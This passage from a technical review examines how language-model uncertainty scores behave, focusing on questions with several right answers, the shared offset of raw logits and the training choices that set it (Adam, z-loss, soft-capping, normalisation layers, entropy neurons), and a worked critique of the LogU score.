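The rescaled probabilities have an entropy of 1.07 in both cases, although the model gives three times as much probability to unsampled answers in the second. Evidential semantic entropy keeps this missing probability, assigns it to the set of all possible answers, and then divides it equally among five meanings: the two kings, Elizabeth II, some other Queen Elizabeth, and anything else. The vague answer "queen elizabeth" could refer to either queen, so the method splits its probability between them. The resulting entropy is 1.27 in the first case and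 1.52 in the second.

Like LogU, the method recovers something that a normalisation discards. But the normalisation here is the rescaling over the sample, which discards ordinary probability that softmax has already produced. The word "evidence" in the method's name comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, which assigns belief to sets of possibilities. It does not refer to raw logits.

Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested ten models on four datasets, with five sampled answers per question. Their score beat each of seven alternatives in a statistically significant majority of the 40 model-dataset combinations. The gains were often small: for Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 83.2%, against 81.7% for semantic entropy. The score can help when all samples agree. For example, Falcon 40B attributed Sergeant Cuff, a Wilkie Collins character, to Charles Dickens. Semantic entropy was 0, but 20% of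 the probability lay outside the sampled answers and the new score was 0.47. For a correct answer, "albedo", semantic entropy was also 0 and the new score was 0.28.

Neither kind of entropy distinguishes ignorance from having several right answers. If a model answers "Elsa" half the time and "Anna" the other half, its answers fall into two groups by meaning, so its semantic entropy is high even if both answers are right. The probability of answers that were not sampled is ambiguous too, because some of those answers may also be right. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues restrict their method to short answers, since a long answer has a low probability even when the model has little uncertainty about the content.

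### Asking again and training on pairs

In 2024, Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed a method for distinguishing ignorance from several right answers. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with the first answer in the prompt. If the model has learned about both princesses, it should name each one about as often as before, but if it hasn't, it may repeat the answer in the prompt. The method measures this dependence as the mutual information between the two answers, which is the divergence of their joint distribution from the product of their separate distributions. When each answer is split evenly between two options, the mutual information is 0 if the answers are independent and log 2, or 0.69, if the second always repeats the first.

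This works only if a knowledgeable model ignores the suggested answer. Tomov and colleagues consider that unrealistic, citing research on how models respond when the prompt contradicts what they have learned. A model may repeat the suggested answer because it follows prompts readily, or ignore it because it firmly holds a false belief.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues proposed training on pairs instead in *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024). For each question, the model learns to predict two answers drawn independently from the true distribution. The two forecasters from the coin example now make different predictions. The one who is certain that the coin is fair gives two heads a probability of 0.25. The one who suspects a trick coin gives it 0.5, because the first toss would reveal which coin it is. The difference

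p(two heads) − p(heads)²

is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.25 for the second. It equals the variance of the coin's unknown probability of heads, which is exactly the second-order information that a single toss cannot reward. A model that knows the true distribution has nothing to learn from the first answer and so no reason to "cheat" by looking at it. The price is a training set with two independent answers to each question, which ordinary text rarely supplies.

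### Tests on questions with several right answers

*MAQA* contains 2,042 questions that each require more than one answer: 642 on world knowledge, 400 on mathematics and 1,000 on common sense. Yang and colleagues asked six open-weight models to list all the answers and computed scores from each answer's first token. The single-answer controls were different questions, so differences in difficulty may contribute to the results. On world knowledge, the average AUROC of entropy fell from 74.9% with one right answer to 68.2% with several. For agreement among five sampled responses, measured on a partly different set of models, it fell only from 81.0% to 78.8%. Each of these responses was a complete list, though, so a model that could list every right answer could produce matching responses. Its responses would not match if it gave only one answer at a time and picked a different one each time.

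Tomov and colleagues built two datasets of questions with several good answers, MAQA\* with 468 questions and AmbigQA\* with 2,553. To estimate the true distribution, they counted how often each answer appears in English Wikipedia together with key words from the question. For example, a model asked for one essential component of the fire triangle should give a probability of 0.35 to heat, 0.36 to fuel and 0.29 to oxygen. Counts from another large text collection gave similar distributions.

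The experiments test, on six models, how well each score ranks questions by the epistemic part of the loss, KL(p\* ‖ p). The measure is interpreted like AUROC. TriviaQA, where each question has one right answer, is the comparison dataset.

| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 73–91% | 52–59% | 57–67% |
| Maximum sentence probability | 69–79% | 49–56% | 56–64% |
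| Iterative prompting | 69–90% | 53–60% | 56–66% |
| Disagreement among three models | 85–87% | 50–51% | 58–60% |
| Linear probe on internal activations | 65–75% | 57–65% | 56–59% |

Scores based on samples or on several models got worse as the true distribution became more spread out. For the most ambiguous questions, they ranked the models' errors in the wrong order because a flat prediction was closer to the truth than a sharp one.

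Despite these figures, the scores may still be useful for finding wrong answers. Tomov and colleagues test whether a model assigns the right probability to each possible answer, which is stricter than testing whether the answer it gives is correct. For example, a model that always answers "heat" when asked to name a component of the fire triangle is always right, but its divergence from the reference distribution is infinite because it gives fuel and oxygen no probability.

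Goloburda and colleagues used correctness instead. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single answer, one with several acceptable answers (such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one too vague to answer. In three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, all types of score correlated best with correctness on the single-answer questions. Token-probability scores and agreement scores both overstate uncertainty when a question has several acceptable answers, but token-probability scores could perform better on these questions. Goloburda and colleagues explain that it is hard to distinguish varied right answers from varied wrong ones using agreement scores. For vague questions, asking the model to state its own confidence worked well.

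### The few tests that included raw logits

None of these three studies tested a raw-logit score. *MAQA* includes a method called "Max Logit", but its formula applies softmax first, so the score is the top probability. The probes that Tomov and colleagues trained read internal activations, not the logits computed from them.

Ma and colleagues tested LogU on a task with several right labels. They asked LLaMA models to name an emotion expressed in a tweet, and used LogU's epistemic score to decide whether to add a second one. A correct second label earned a point and a wrong one incurred a penalty. LogU had the best total for all six models. It beat entropy by 86.2% to 74.9% on LLaMA-2 13B, but only by 83.9% to 82.3% on the smallest LLaMA-3 model.

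The baselines are hard to interpret because one added a second label when the top probability was high and the other when the entropy was high, yet high entropy usually goes with a low top probability. Ma and colleagues did not compare LogU with the more direct rule of adding the second label when its own probability is high enough. The experiment therefore does not show whether LogU's advantage came from the offset or from weak baselines.

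Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, provide a test by a different group. They included Semantic Energy, which scores groups of sampled answers using unnormalised logits, and compared it with five other scores on AmbigQA, where over half the questions have several plausible answers. For each score they trained a small network to predict errors, and measured how much accuracy improved when they discarded the answers most likely to be wrong. On this scale 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The results for Qwen3 14B include:

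| Score | AmbigQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Energy | 0.392 | 0.754 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.641 |
| Maximum sequence probability | 0.483 | 0.738 |
| CoCoA (probability combined with agreement) | 0.538 | 0.753 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.014 | 0.204 |

Semantic Energy beat semantic entropy on TriviaQA, where most questions have one clear answer, but did worse than it on AmbigQA. If raw logits distinguished ignorance from several right answers, its advantage should be larger on AmbigQA. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the offset, because the two scores also differ in how they combine tokens and samples. The result for iterative prompting also suggests caution about implementations, since Tomov and colleagues found that method effective on TriviaQA.

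Staliūnaitė and colleagues also tested how well each measure alone could tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. On AmbigQA with Llama 3.1 8B, Semantic Energy and semantic entropy both had an AUROC of 54%, barely better than guessing, while classifiers trained on the model's internal activations reached 71% to 73%. Adding a separate estimate of ambiguity to the error predictor raised Semantic Energy's result on AmbigQA from 0.392 to 0.520, so the raw-logit score had not already supplied that information.

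## Checking what sets the size of a model's logits

The only information that raw logits contain and the probabilities don't is the logits' shared offset, which developers can change a great deal while hardly changing the model's predictions. Before interpreting raw logits, a user should therefore check whether the output matrix is also the input embedding, which optimiser trained the model, whether the training loss penalised large logits, whether the model caps its logits, and which normalisation layer comes before the output matrix.

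### The loss does not train the offset

Training changes the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient of the loss. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the logits is

∂loss/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token. The probabilities add up to 1 and so do the yᵢ, so the gradient's entries add up to zero. In the toy model, with "Canberra" as the next token, they are −0.2946, 0.2595 and 0.0351. The gradient therefore has no component along the shared offset.

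The same is true of the weights. The gradient for row i of the output matrix W is (pᵢ − yᵢ)h, where the hidden state h is the same for every row, so these gradients also add up to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes μ, the mean of the rows. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step changes the toy model's rows from (1, 2), (1, 1) and (0, 1) to about (1.059, 2.029), (0.948, 0.974) and (−0.007, 0.996). The mean row is (0.667, 1.333) before and after. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, prove this for gradient descent with and without momentum, counting only the gradient from the matrix's use in the output layer.

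The rest of the network learns nothing about μ either. It receives its training signal through the hidden state, whose gradient is

∂loss/∂h = Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) wᵢ

Each row wᵢ is μ plus a remainder, and μ is multiplied by a sum that equals zero. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) uses this to show that shifting μ changes neither the predictions nor the gradients in exact arithmetic. In the toy model, the gradient is (−0.035, −0.295) both for the original rows and after adding (5, 0) to every row.

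The mean logit at a position is μ·h, because averaging the dot products gives the dot product with the average row. The loss never trains this number directly, but training changes h and therefore μ·h. A small step of size s against the gradient raises the toy model's mean logit by 0.42s with the original rows and by 0.59s with the shifted ones, although the loss falls equally in both. Cross-entropy constrains only the gaps between logits, although Ma and colleagues justify LogU partly by arguing that cross-entropy constrains the logits themselves.

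The offset could still be informative by accident. The hidden state encodes features the model has detected in the text, and its component along μ might differ between familiar and unfamiliar questions.

### What moves the mean row

The starting weights have little effect on the mean logit. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, draw each entry of the embeddings at random with a standard deviation of 1/√d, where d is the hidden size. Averaging 50,304 such rows gives a mean row of length about 0.0045. With d = 1,024 and a hidden state of length 32, the mean logit would lie between −0.14 and 0.14. If gradient descent trained the output matrix from these weights, the mean logit would stay close to zero.

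Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step, which shrinks μ by the same factor. Among equivalent output matrices, it therefore favours the centred one, which has the smallest sum of squared weights. This effect can be too weak to matter. In tests by Stollenwerk and colleagues, weight decay only slightly reduced the divergence of the mean logit at high learning rates.

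Many models use one matrix both to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, an arrangement called tied embeddings. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3-1.7B, an open model from Alibaba with a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, as one of them. A tied row also receives a gradient from its use as an input. These input gradients need not add up to zero, so even plain gradient descent can move μ. Subtracting a vector from every row of a tied matrix would also change the model's inputs, so testing an equivalent matrix requires a separate copy for the output.

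The largest known influence is Adam, the optimiser that most developers of language models use. It keeps a running average m̂ᵢ of each weight's gradient and a running average v̂ᵢ of the squared gradient (the second moment), and changes the weight by

Δwᵢ = −η m̂ᵢ / (√v̂ᵢ + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε a tiny constant. The averages m̂ᵢ still add up to zero over the tokens, but dividing each by a different number breaks the balance. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that the second moment is roughly proportional to how often a token occurs. A token that is 100 times rarer therefore moves about 10 times as far for the same gradient.

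Suppose "Melbourne" is 100 times rarer than the other two cities. When "Canberra" comes next, the "Canberra" row moves by 0.295 units along h, the "Sydney" row by −0.259 and the "Melbourne" row by −0.351 instead of −0.035. These movements sum to −0.316, so the mean row moves against h and the mean logit at this position falls. If "Melbourne" had come next, the mean logit would have risen.

To test the explanation, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained pairs of models with standard Adam and with Coupled Adam, which gives all rows the same second moment. For models with 125 million parameters, the results were:

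| Training tokens | Length of μ, standard Adam | Length of μ, Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 1.10 | 0.02 |
| 10 billion | 1.58 | 0.05 |
| 20 billion | 2.14 | 0.11 |

After 20 billion tokens of standard training, the length of the mean row was 82% of the average row length, so the rows shared a large component. The model trained with Coupled Adam had a slightly lower loss (2.97 against 3.03) and a mean row close to zero. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues made a similar comparison with untied matrices. When they trained only the output matrix by gradient descent with momentum and kept Adam for everything else, the overall size of the logits stayed nearly constant over long training instead of growing.

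Adam does open a route by which exposure could affect the offset. Leaving out momentum and treating each row's step size ηᵢ as a single number, one training step adds

Δμ = (h/V) Σᵢ ηᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)

to the mean row. The mean row is thus a weighted sum of past hidden states, and a question seen 3,000 times contributes 3,000 terms to it. But the sign of each term depends on whether rare or common tokens were underpredicted. Once the probabilities match the proportions in the data, the terms for a question average out to zero for fixed step sizes. The offset could therefore rise with exposure, fall with it or do neither. The frequency that Adam responds to is the frequency of tokens, whereas LogU needs the offset to reflect how often the model has seen a question's answers.

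### Offsets in released models

Kim (2026), in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers*, measured the offset in two families of open models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and EleutherAI's Pythia, on Wikipedia text. The last column below gives the 99th percentile of the mean logit's absolute value, which only 1% of positions exceed. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

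| Model | Perplexity | Absolute mean logit, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42.6 | 264 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 29.6 | 274 |
| GPT-2 Large | 25.4 | 8.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 41.7 | 757 |
| Pythia-410M | 24.8 | 6.8 |
| Pythia-1B | 17.4 | 2.7 |

GPT-2 and Pythia-160M predict the text about equally well, but one model's offset is almost three times the other's. The offsets of GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large differ by a factor of 32. Tied embeddings do not explain the large offsets, since GPT-2 has tied embeddings and Pythia-160M does not. When Kim centred each output matrix, the offset vanished and the perplexity stayed the same, so comparing raw logits between models is meaningless. The table does not show whether differences between positions within one model carry information.

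The table also leaves out the sign of the mean logit, but Kim's other figures show that most of GPT-2's largest means are negative. The log-partition of centred logits is at least log V, the value it has when all V logits are equal. So if the mean logit at a position is positive, the log-partition of the raw logits must exceed log V by at least that mean. In GPT-2, the mean logit is more than 263.9 in absolute value at 1% of positions, but the log-partition is further than 263.5 from log V at only 0.1% of positions, so few of those large means can be positive. Centring also shows how far the leading tokens are above the mean, which implies that at nearly 1% of positions even GPT-2's most probable token has a logit below about −230.

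These logits cannot be used directly as evidence, because evidence must be non-negative. Setting negative values to zero would give every token at these positions zero evidence, however confident the prediction. Other models have positive mean logits. *Weak-Driven Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 3.65 for Qwen3-4B-Base.

Fine-tuning can shift the offset again, so a user should measure it in the exact version of the model that will produce the answers. In the same experiments, the mean logit was 2.87 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.97 after a further stage in which the model trained together with its own earlier version. Over that further stage, the standard deviation of the logits went only from 3.18 to 3.16 and the entropy from 0.44 to 0.48. These figures are averages over 200 training examples and don't show how the ranking of individual answers changed.

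A large offset also reduces numerical precision. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers are 1 apart between 128 and 256, and 2 apart between 256 and 512, so rounding would erase most of the differences that matter between GPT-2's extreme logits. Stollenwerk and colleagues give the example of eleven tokens, one with a logit of 128.5 and ten with 128. The first should have a probability of 0.142, but rounding its logit to 128 lowers this to 0.091, the same as the others.

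An offset that is harmless in theory can ruin a training run when the output matrix is in low precision. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues trained small models with deliberately high learning rates for 28 times the usual number of tokens. Models that stored and computed the output matrix in bfloat16 failed first, and those that only computed with it in bfloat16 failed later. Models that used 32-bit numbers for it remained stable, although their logits grew too. It is also better to run the output matrix in 32 bits when computing raw-logit scores, because converting finished bfloat16 logits to 32 bits does not restore the lost digits.

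### Penalties on the logits

Developers add stabilisers to training to prevent such failures, and in doing so they often remove the quantity that raw-logit scores are meant to use. The most common one is z-loss, which adds a penalty on the log-partition L to the training loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λL²

The usual λ is 0.0001. For the toy model, with L = 4.35, the penalty is only 0.0019, compared with a cross-entropy of 0.35. But the penalty's gradient with respect to logit i is 2λLpᵢ, which sums to 2λL over all the logits. The cross-entropy gradient sums to zero, so it doesn't push the shared offset up or down, and even a weak penalty can move the offset a long way over many steps.

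The penalty is zero when L is zero. Each logit is log pᵢ + L, so the raw logits then equal the log-probabilities, and any score computed from them is computed from probabilities. All logits are also negative or zero, even those of the most probable tokens. If z-loss doesn't bring L exactly to zero, L still varies between positions, and this variation is the only information a raw-logit score can add in such a model.

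Kim trained GPT-2 for a further 4,800 steps with and without z-loss, using log V instead of zero as the target for L. The 99.9th percentile of the distance from the target was 246.8 without the penalty and 21.8 with it, while the perplexities were almost the same, at 21.05 and 21.07. Two models that predict text almost equally well can therefore have very different log-partitions because of one term in the training loss.

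Google used z-loss to train PaLM. According to Stollenwerk and colleagues, later models that use it include the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 and Meta's Chameleon. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues report that the 2026 training recipe of Marin, an open model project, also uses z-loss, and that removing it made the results substantially worse.

Baichuan 2, a Chinese open model from 2023, uses a variant of z-loss called max-z loss, which penalises the square of the largest logit instead of the square of the log-partition L. If the largest logit is zero everywhere, each logit is log pᵢ − log p_max, where p_max is the top probability. The top token's raw logit is then useless as a score because it is the same at every position, and L is −log p_max, which can be computed from the probabilities.

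### Centring the output matrix

Stollenwerk and colleagues proposed two stabilisers that act directly on the mean row, μ. μ-centering subtracts μ from every row after each training step. The mean logit is then exactly zero at every position, so the raw logits equal the centred logits, which softmax preserves. μ-loss adds λ(μ·μ) to the training loss, which keeps μ close to zero but not exactly zero.

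Neither makes the log-partition constant. But when the logits are centred, it equals minus the mean log-probability, so a score based on it gives no information beyond the full list of probabilities.

The two centring methods were compared with z-loss, weight decay, soft-capping and no stabiliser in models of 16 to 221 million parameters, at seven learning rates. Both centring methods and soft-capping kept training stable more reliably than z-loss. With z-loss and soft-capping, the mean row μ still grew long at high learning rates, but the mean logits stayed bounded and negative. This fits the algebra for z-loss, because the mean log-probability can never be above −log V, which is −10.8 for the 50,304-token vocabulary in these tests. Measuring μ·h on real text is therefore a better way to check the offset than measuring the length of μ.

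### Caps that let the offset affect the probabilities

Soft-capping changes the model itself. Google's Gemma 2 passes each logit through the function

zᵢ → c tanh(zᵢ/c)

with c = 30 before applying softmax, and Gemma 4 also has a soft cap. The function leaves small logits almost unchanged and squeezes large ones, so none can go beyond 30 or −30.

Adding a constant before the cap does change the probabilities, because the curve flattens towards its ends:

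| Logits before the cap | Logits after the cap | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1 | 3.98, 2.99, 1.00 | 0.70, 0.26, 0.04 |
| 24, 23, 21 | 19.92, 19.35, 18.13 | 0.58, 0.33, 0.10 |

An offset of 20 shrinks the gap between the top two logits from 0.99 to 0.57 and flattens the distribution. With the cap, the cross-entropy loss depends on the offset in the raw logits, so training can shape the offset and the probabilities partly reflect it. When all the leading tokens have high raw logits, a capped model is less confident than it would be with the same gaps near zero. A user needs to know whether the software returns logits from before or after the cap, since the two can differ by several points.

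The stabilisers leave recognisable traces when they work as intended:

| Stabiliser | Trace in the raw logits | Models |
|---|---|---|
| z-loss | Log-partition near zero (or another fixed target) | PaLM, OLMo 2, Olmo 3, Chameleon, Marin |
| Max-z loss | Largest logit near zero | Baichuan 2 |
| μ-centering, μ-loss | Mean logit at or near zero | Test models only, in the 2026 paper |
| Soft-capping | No logit beyond the cap | Gemma 2, Gemma 4 |

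If a model's documentation does not describe its training loss, a user can compute the mean, maximum and log-partition of the logits at a few hundred positions and look for these traces. If the log-partition barely varies, a raw-logit score will probably rank answers almost exactly as their log-probabilities do.

### Why a longer vector does not mean larger logits

The spread of the logits, unlike their offset, determines the probabilities, so the loss trains it at every step. A network might be expected to widen the gaps by making its internal vector longer. The final normalisation layer prevents this. It takes the vector x that the preceding layers have built up and computes

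h = γ ⊙ (x − m) / s + β

where m is the mean of the entries of x, s is their standard deviation, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. This is LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses. LLaMA and many newer models use RMSNorm, which leaves out m and β and divides by the root mean square of the entries.

Doubling x doubles s and leaves h unchanged, so the gaps between logits depend on the direction of x. The learned vectors still affect the offset. In GPT-2, β adds the same amount, μ·β, to the mean logit at every position. This raises or lowers all scores together, so it cannot change their ranking. Models that use RMSNorm can differ in whether they include a learned γ. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues compared the two versions in five pairs of otherwise identical training runs and found that including γ greatly reduced the growth of the mean logit.

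A network can still control its confidence by adding to x in a direction that the output matrix ignores. Give the toy model a third hidden entry that no token's row uses, and suppose the normalisation scales every vector to a length of √5, or 2.24. The vector (2, 1, 0) already has that length and produces the logits 4, 3 and 1. Now let an earlier layer add 2 to the third entry. The vector (2, 1, 2) has a length of 3, so the normalisation multiplies everything by 0.745:

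| Vector before normalisation | Logits | Top probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 4, 3, 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (2, 1, 2) | 2.98, 2.24, 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.83 |

The added entry contributes nothing to any logit but uses up part of the fixed length, so all the gaps between logits shrink by a quarter. The order of the tokens stays the same.

### Entropy neurons

Real models do this through a few units in their feed-forward layers, which Gurnee and colleagues named entropy neurons in 2024. Like any feed-forward neuron, an active entropy neuron adds a multiple of a fixed vector to x. Entropy neurons have unusually large output weights but hardly affect the differences between logits, which seemed odd for units in the last layer.

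In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained how entropy neurons work. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the 768 directions in the hidden state have almost no effect on the logits, and entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions. They are probably the directions that Carlini and colleagues missed when they counted 757 dimensions.

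To test whether the neurons act through the normalisation, they fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured how much the loss changed on 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the measurement with the normalisation's divisor held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results barely differed. For six entropy neurons, holding the divisor fixed made the effect much smaller, so most of the effect had come through the rescaling. They also found similar neurons in LLaMA-2 7B, Gemma 2B, Phi-2 and two Pythia models.

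To test what the entropy neurons do, the team gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of text followed by the same 100 tokens, which makes the second half easy to predict. One entropy neuron became much more active in the second half. Holding its activation to the earlier level cut the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron had been keeping the model from becoming too confident. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly raised the loss when the model was right but prevented very large losses when the model was confidently wrong.

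Later work supports the mechanism but suggests it has a limited role. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced the divisor in every normalisation layer of GPT-2 with a constant and fine-tuned the models. The models predicted text nearly as well as before, but fixing the entropy neurons at their averages no longer had any effect. GPT-2 Medium also became overconfident, and its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues think the loss of the neurons' effect is too small a change to explain all of this overconfidence.

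*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) links entropy neurons to conflicts between what a model has learned and what its prompt contains, and finds that these neurons suppress copying from the prompt. Entropy neurons do not seem to explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) selected the ten clearest entropy neurons in each version and found that most were the same, with similar weights.

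The rescaling multiplies the offset as well as the gaps, which matters for raw-logit scores. In the toy model, the mean logit falls from 2.67 to 1.99 as the prediction becomes less confident, so a raw-logit score would correctly indicate less certainty. In a model like GPT-2, the effect is reversed. If all the leading logits are near −100, shrinking them by a quarter raises them to about −75, and a score that treats higher logits as stronger evidence would rise as the model's confidence fell.

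## Scoring tokens with logits as evidence: LogU

Ma and colleagues introduced LogU in February 2025 as a score that needs only one pass through an existing model and no extra training. Its formulas come from evidential deep learning, where a classifier is trained to output evidence, but LogU applies them to the raw logits of an ordinarily trained model.

### Evidence in a trained classifier

*Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) proposes that a classifier output a Dirichlet distribution instead of one probability per class. A Dirichlet for K classes has K positive parameters α₁, …, α_K with sum α₀. Its density at a list of probabilities p is proportional to

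Πₖ pₖ^(αₖ − 1)

The average probability of class k is αₖ/α₀, and a larger α₀ concentrates the density around the average.

The network produces a non-negative amount of evidence eₖ for each class, and the Dirichlet parameter is αₖ = eₖ + 1. Subjective logic, an extension of probability that includes a way to express "I don't know", then gives each class a belief bₖ and the whole prediction an uncertainty u:

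bₖ = eₖ/S, u = K/S, where S = Σₖ (eₖ + 1)

The beliefs and u add up to 1. With three classes and no evidence, u is 1. With evidence of 9 for one class and none for the others, S is 12, the belief in that class is 0.75 and u is 0.25. *Deep, spatially coherent Inverse Sensor Models with Uncertainty Incorporation* (2019), which applies these formulas to sensor readings, divides u equally among the classes to get ordinary probabilities. This gives the class with evidence of 9 a probability of 0.75 + 0.25/3 = 0.83.

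A network's raw outputs can be negative, so an evidential classifier uses a function that converts them to non-negative evidence. The version in *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) uses softplus, log(1 + exp(f)), which turns an output of 20 into evidence of 20 and an output of −3 into 0.05. The training loss is the expected cross-entropy under the Dirichlet plus a weighted KL penalty for departing from the uniform Dirichlet, so that inputs without evidence keep a high uncertainty. The expected cross-entropy equals ψ(S) − ψ(α_y) for the right class y, where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of log Γ, and ψ(x) is close to log x for large x.

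### From logits to a score

LogU skips this training and starts from an answer that the model has generated by greedy decoding:

1. At each position, take the K largest logits as Dirichlet parameters α₁, …, α_K, and let α₀ be their sum.
2. Compute the aleatoric uncertainty, AU = −Σₖ (αₖ/α₀)(ψ(αₖ + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1)).
3. Compute the epistemic uncertainty, EU = K / Σₖ (αₖ + 1).
4. Compute the token's reliability, R = 1/(AU·EU).
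5. Average R over the M tokens with the lowest reliability.

Ma and colleagues keep only the top K logits because a vocabulary contains many tokens with very low logits, which they regard as noise. They average over the least reliable tokens because an answer's correctness usually depends on a few critical words.

AU is the average entropy of the probability lists that the Dirichlet generates, and its maximum is log K. EU is the uncertainty u from subjective logic. The two formulas are slightly inconsistent because AU uses a logit as the parameter αₖ, while EU uses it as the evidence eₖ, which equals αₖ − 1. The difference hardly matters for large logits.

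EU has a simpler form. Dividing its numerator and denominator by K gives

EU = 1/(1 + z̄)

where z̄ is the mean of the K largest logits. As long as 1 + z̄ is positive, ranking tokens by EU is therefore the same as ranking them by z̄, with no need for a Dirichlet. And z̄ is the mean log-probability of the same K tokens plus the log-partition. Part of EU therefore comes from the probabilities, because the mean log-probability of the top K tokens rises when they share the probability more evenly.

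### Four combinations of AU and EU

Ma and colleagues interpret the combinations of high and low values as four different states of the model. They illustrate them with words from LLaMA-2's answer to a medical question:

| AU | EU | Interpretation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | "I do not know" | Recommending chromium to diabetes patients |
| Low | High | "Lack knowledge, but I suggest" | Repeating "Glucomannan", a product named earlier in the answer |
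| Low | Low | "I am sure" | The fixed phrase "has been" |
| High | Low | "I know more than one answer" | A comma that other words could replace |

Evidential classifiers have the same four cases. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) calls a three-class prediction dominant or balanced, depending on whether one class leads, and certain or uncertain, depending on the total evidence. In LogU, however, "high" and "low" have no fixed meaning. To colour the words in the medical answer, Ma and colleagues set every AU or EU value below the answer's mean to zero, so each word's colour is relative to the rest of that answer.

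The LogU paper classifies the presidents question as high AU and low EU, and the question about the fate of the universe as low AU and high EU. It describes the second combination as somewhat risky because a high probability may only reflect a suggestion. But its reliability experiments count every combination except high AU with high EU as reliable, including this one. Multiplying AU by EU has the same effect, because a low AU can offset a high EU. LogU's final score may therefore rate the answer about the universe as reliable, even though the paper uses that answer as an example of misplaced confidence. To catch confident guesses, a user would have to look at EU separately.

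### A worked example with two candidates

With K = 2 and logits of 20 and 18, EU is 2/(21 + 19) = 0.050. The digamma values are ψ(21) = 3.021, ψ(19) = 2.918 and ψ(39) = 3.651, so AU is (20/38) × 0.630 + (18/38) × 0.733 = 0.679. The table adds three other pairs:

| Logits | Softmax probabilities | AU | EU | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 18 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.679 | 0.050 | 29.5 |
| 30, 28 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.684 | 0.033 | 43.9 |
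| 40, 36 | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.685 | 0.026 | 56.9 |
| 20, 10 | 0.99995, 0.00005 | 0.620 | 0.063 | 25.8 |

Adding 10 to both logits of the first pair leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the reliability by almost half. This increase is intended, but it is an error unless the offset measures evidence.

AU behaves less sensibly. For logits of 20 and 18 it is 0.679, close to the two-candidate maximum of log 2, or 0.693, which would indicate a tie. This is because the Dirichlet's average probabilities, here 0.53 and 0.47, depend on the ratio of the logits, whereas softmax probabilities depend on their difference. Doubling both logits keeps the ratio and makes the softmax distribution more certain, yet AU rises slightly. Even for logits of 20 and 10, where softmax gives the top token nearly all the probability, AU is still 89% of its maximum. This nearly certain prediction also has a lower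 reliability than the first pair, because the weaker runner-up reduces the mean logit.

As the offset grows, the ratios between the leading logits approach 1 and AU approaches log K, regardless of the probabilities. When the leading logits are large compared with the gaps between them, AU barely changes from token to token, and R is close to (1 + z̄)/log K. LogU then ranks tokens almost entirely by the mean of their top logits.

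Shifting the rows of the output matrix can reverse this ranking without changing the probabilities. With K = 2, the toy model's EU is 0.222 at the first position and 0.200 at the second. After the shift, the values are 0.069 and 0.100.

Negative logits break the method. For logits of −100 and −102, EU is 2/(−99 − 101), which gives a negative uncertainty of −0.01. If the top K logits average −1, the formula divides by zero, and the digamma function is undefined at zero and at every negative integer. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* sets negative logits to zero. But if all K are negative, EU is 1 whatever their size, and AU is zero divided by zero. Because no logit can exceed the log-partition, this would happen at every position in a model whose z-loss had brought the log-partition below zero.

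### Does ordinary training produce evidence?

Ma and colleagues give two theoretical arguments for treating the logits of an ordinary language model as evidence. In one, they split the cross-entropy loss into an evidential loss and a term that constrains the logits, which would mean that cross-entropy training already includes evidential training.

Such a split is possible for any evidential loss, because the other term can be defined as whatever remains. Take log(α₀/α_y), a common evidential loss, and suppose the first of two candidates is correct:

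| Logits | Evidential loss | Remaining term | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 18 | 0.642 | −0.515 | 0.127 |
| 30, 28 | 0.659 | −0.532 | 0.127 |

Each term changes with the offset, but the changes cancel. The model trains on the sum, so the constraint does not favour either pair of logits over the other.

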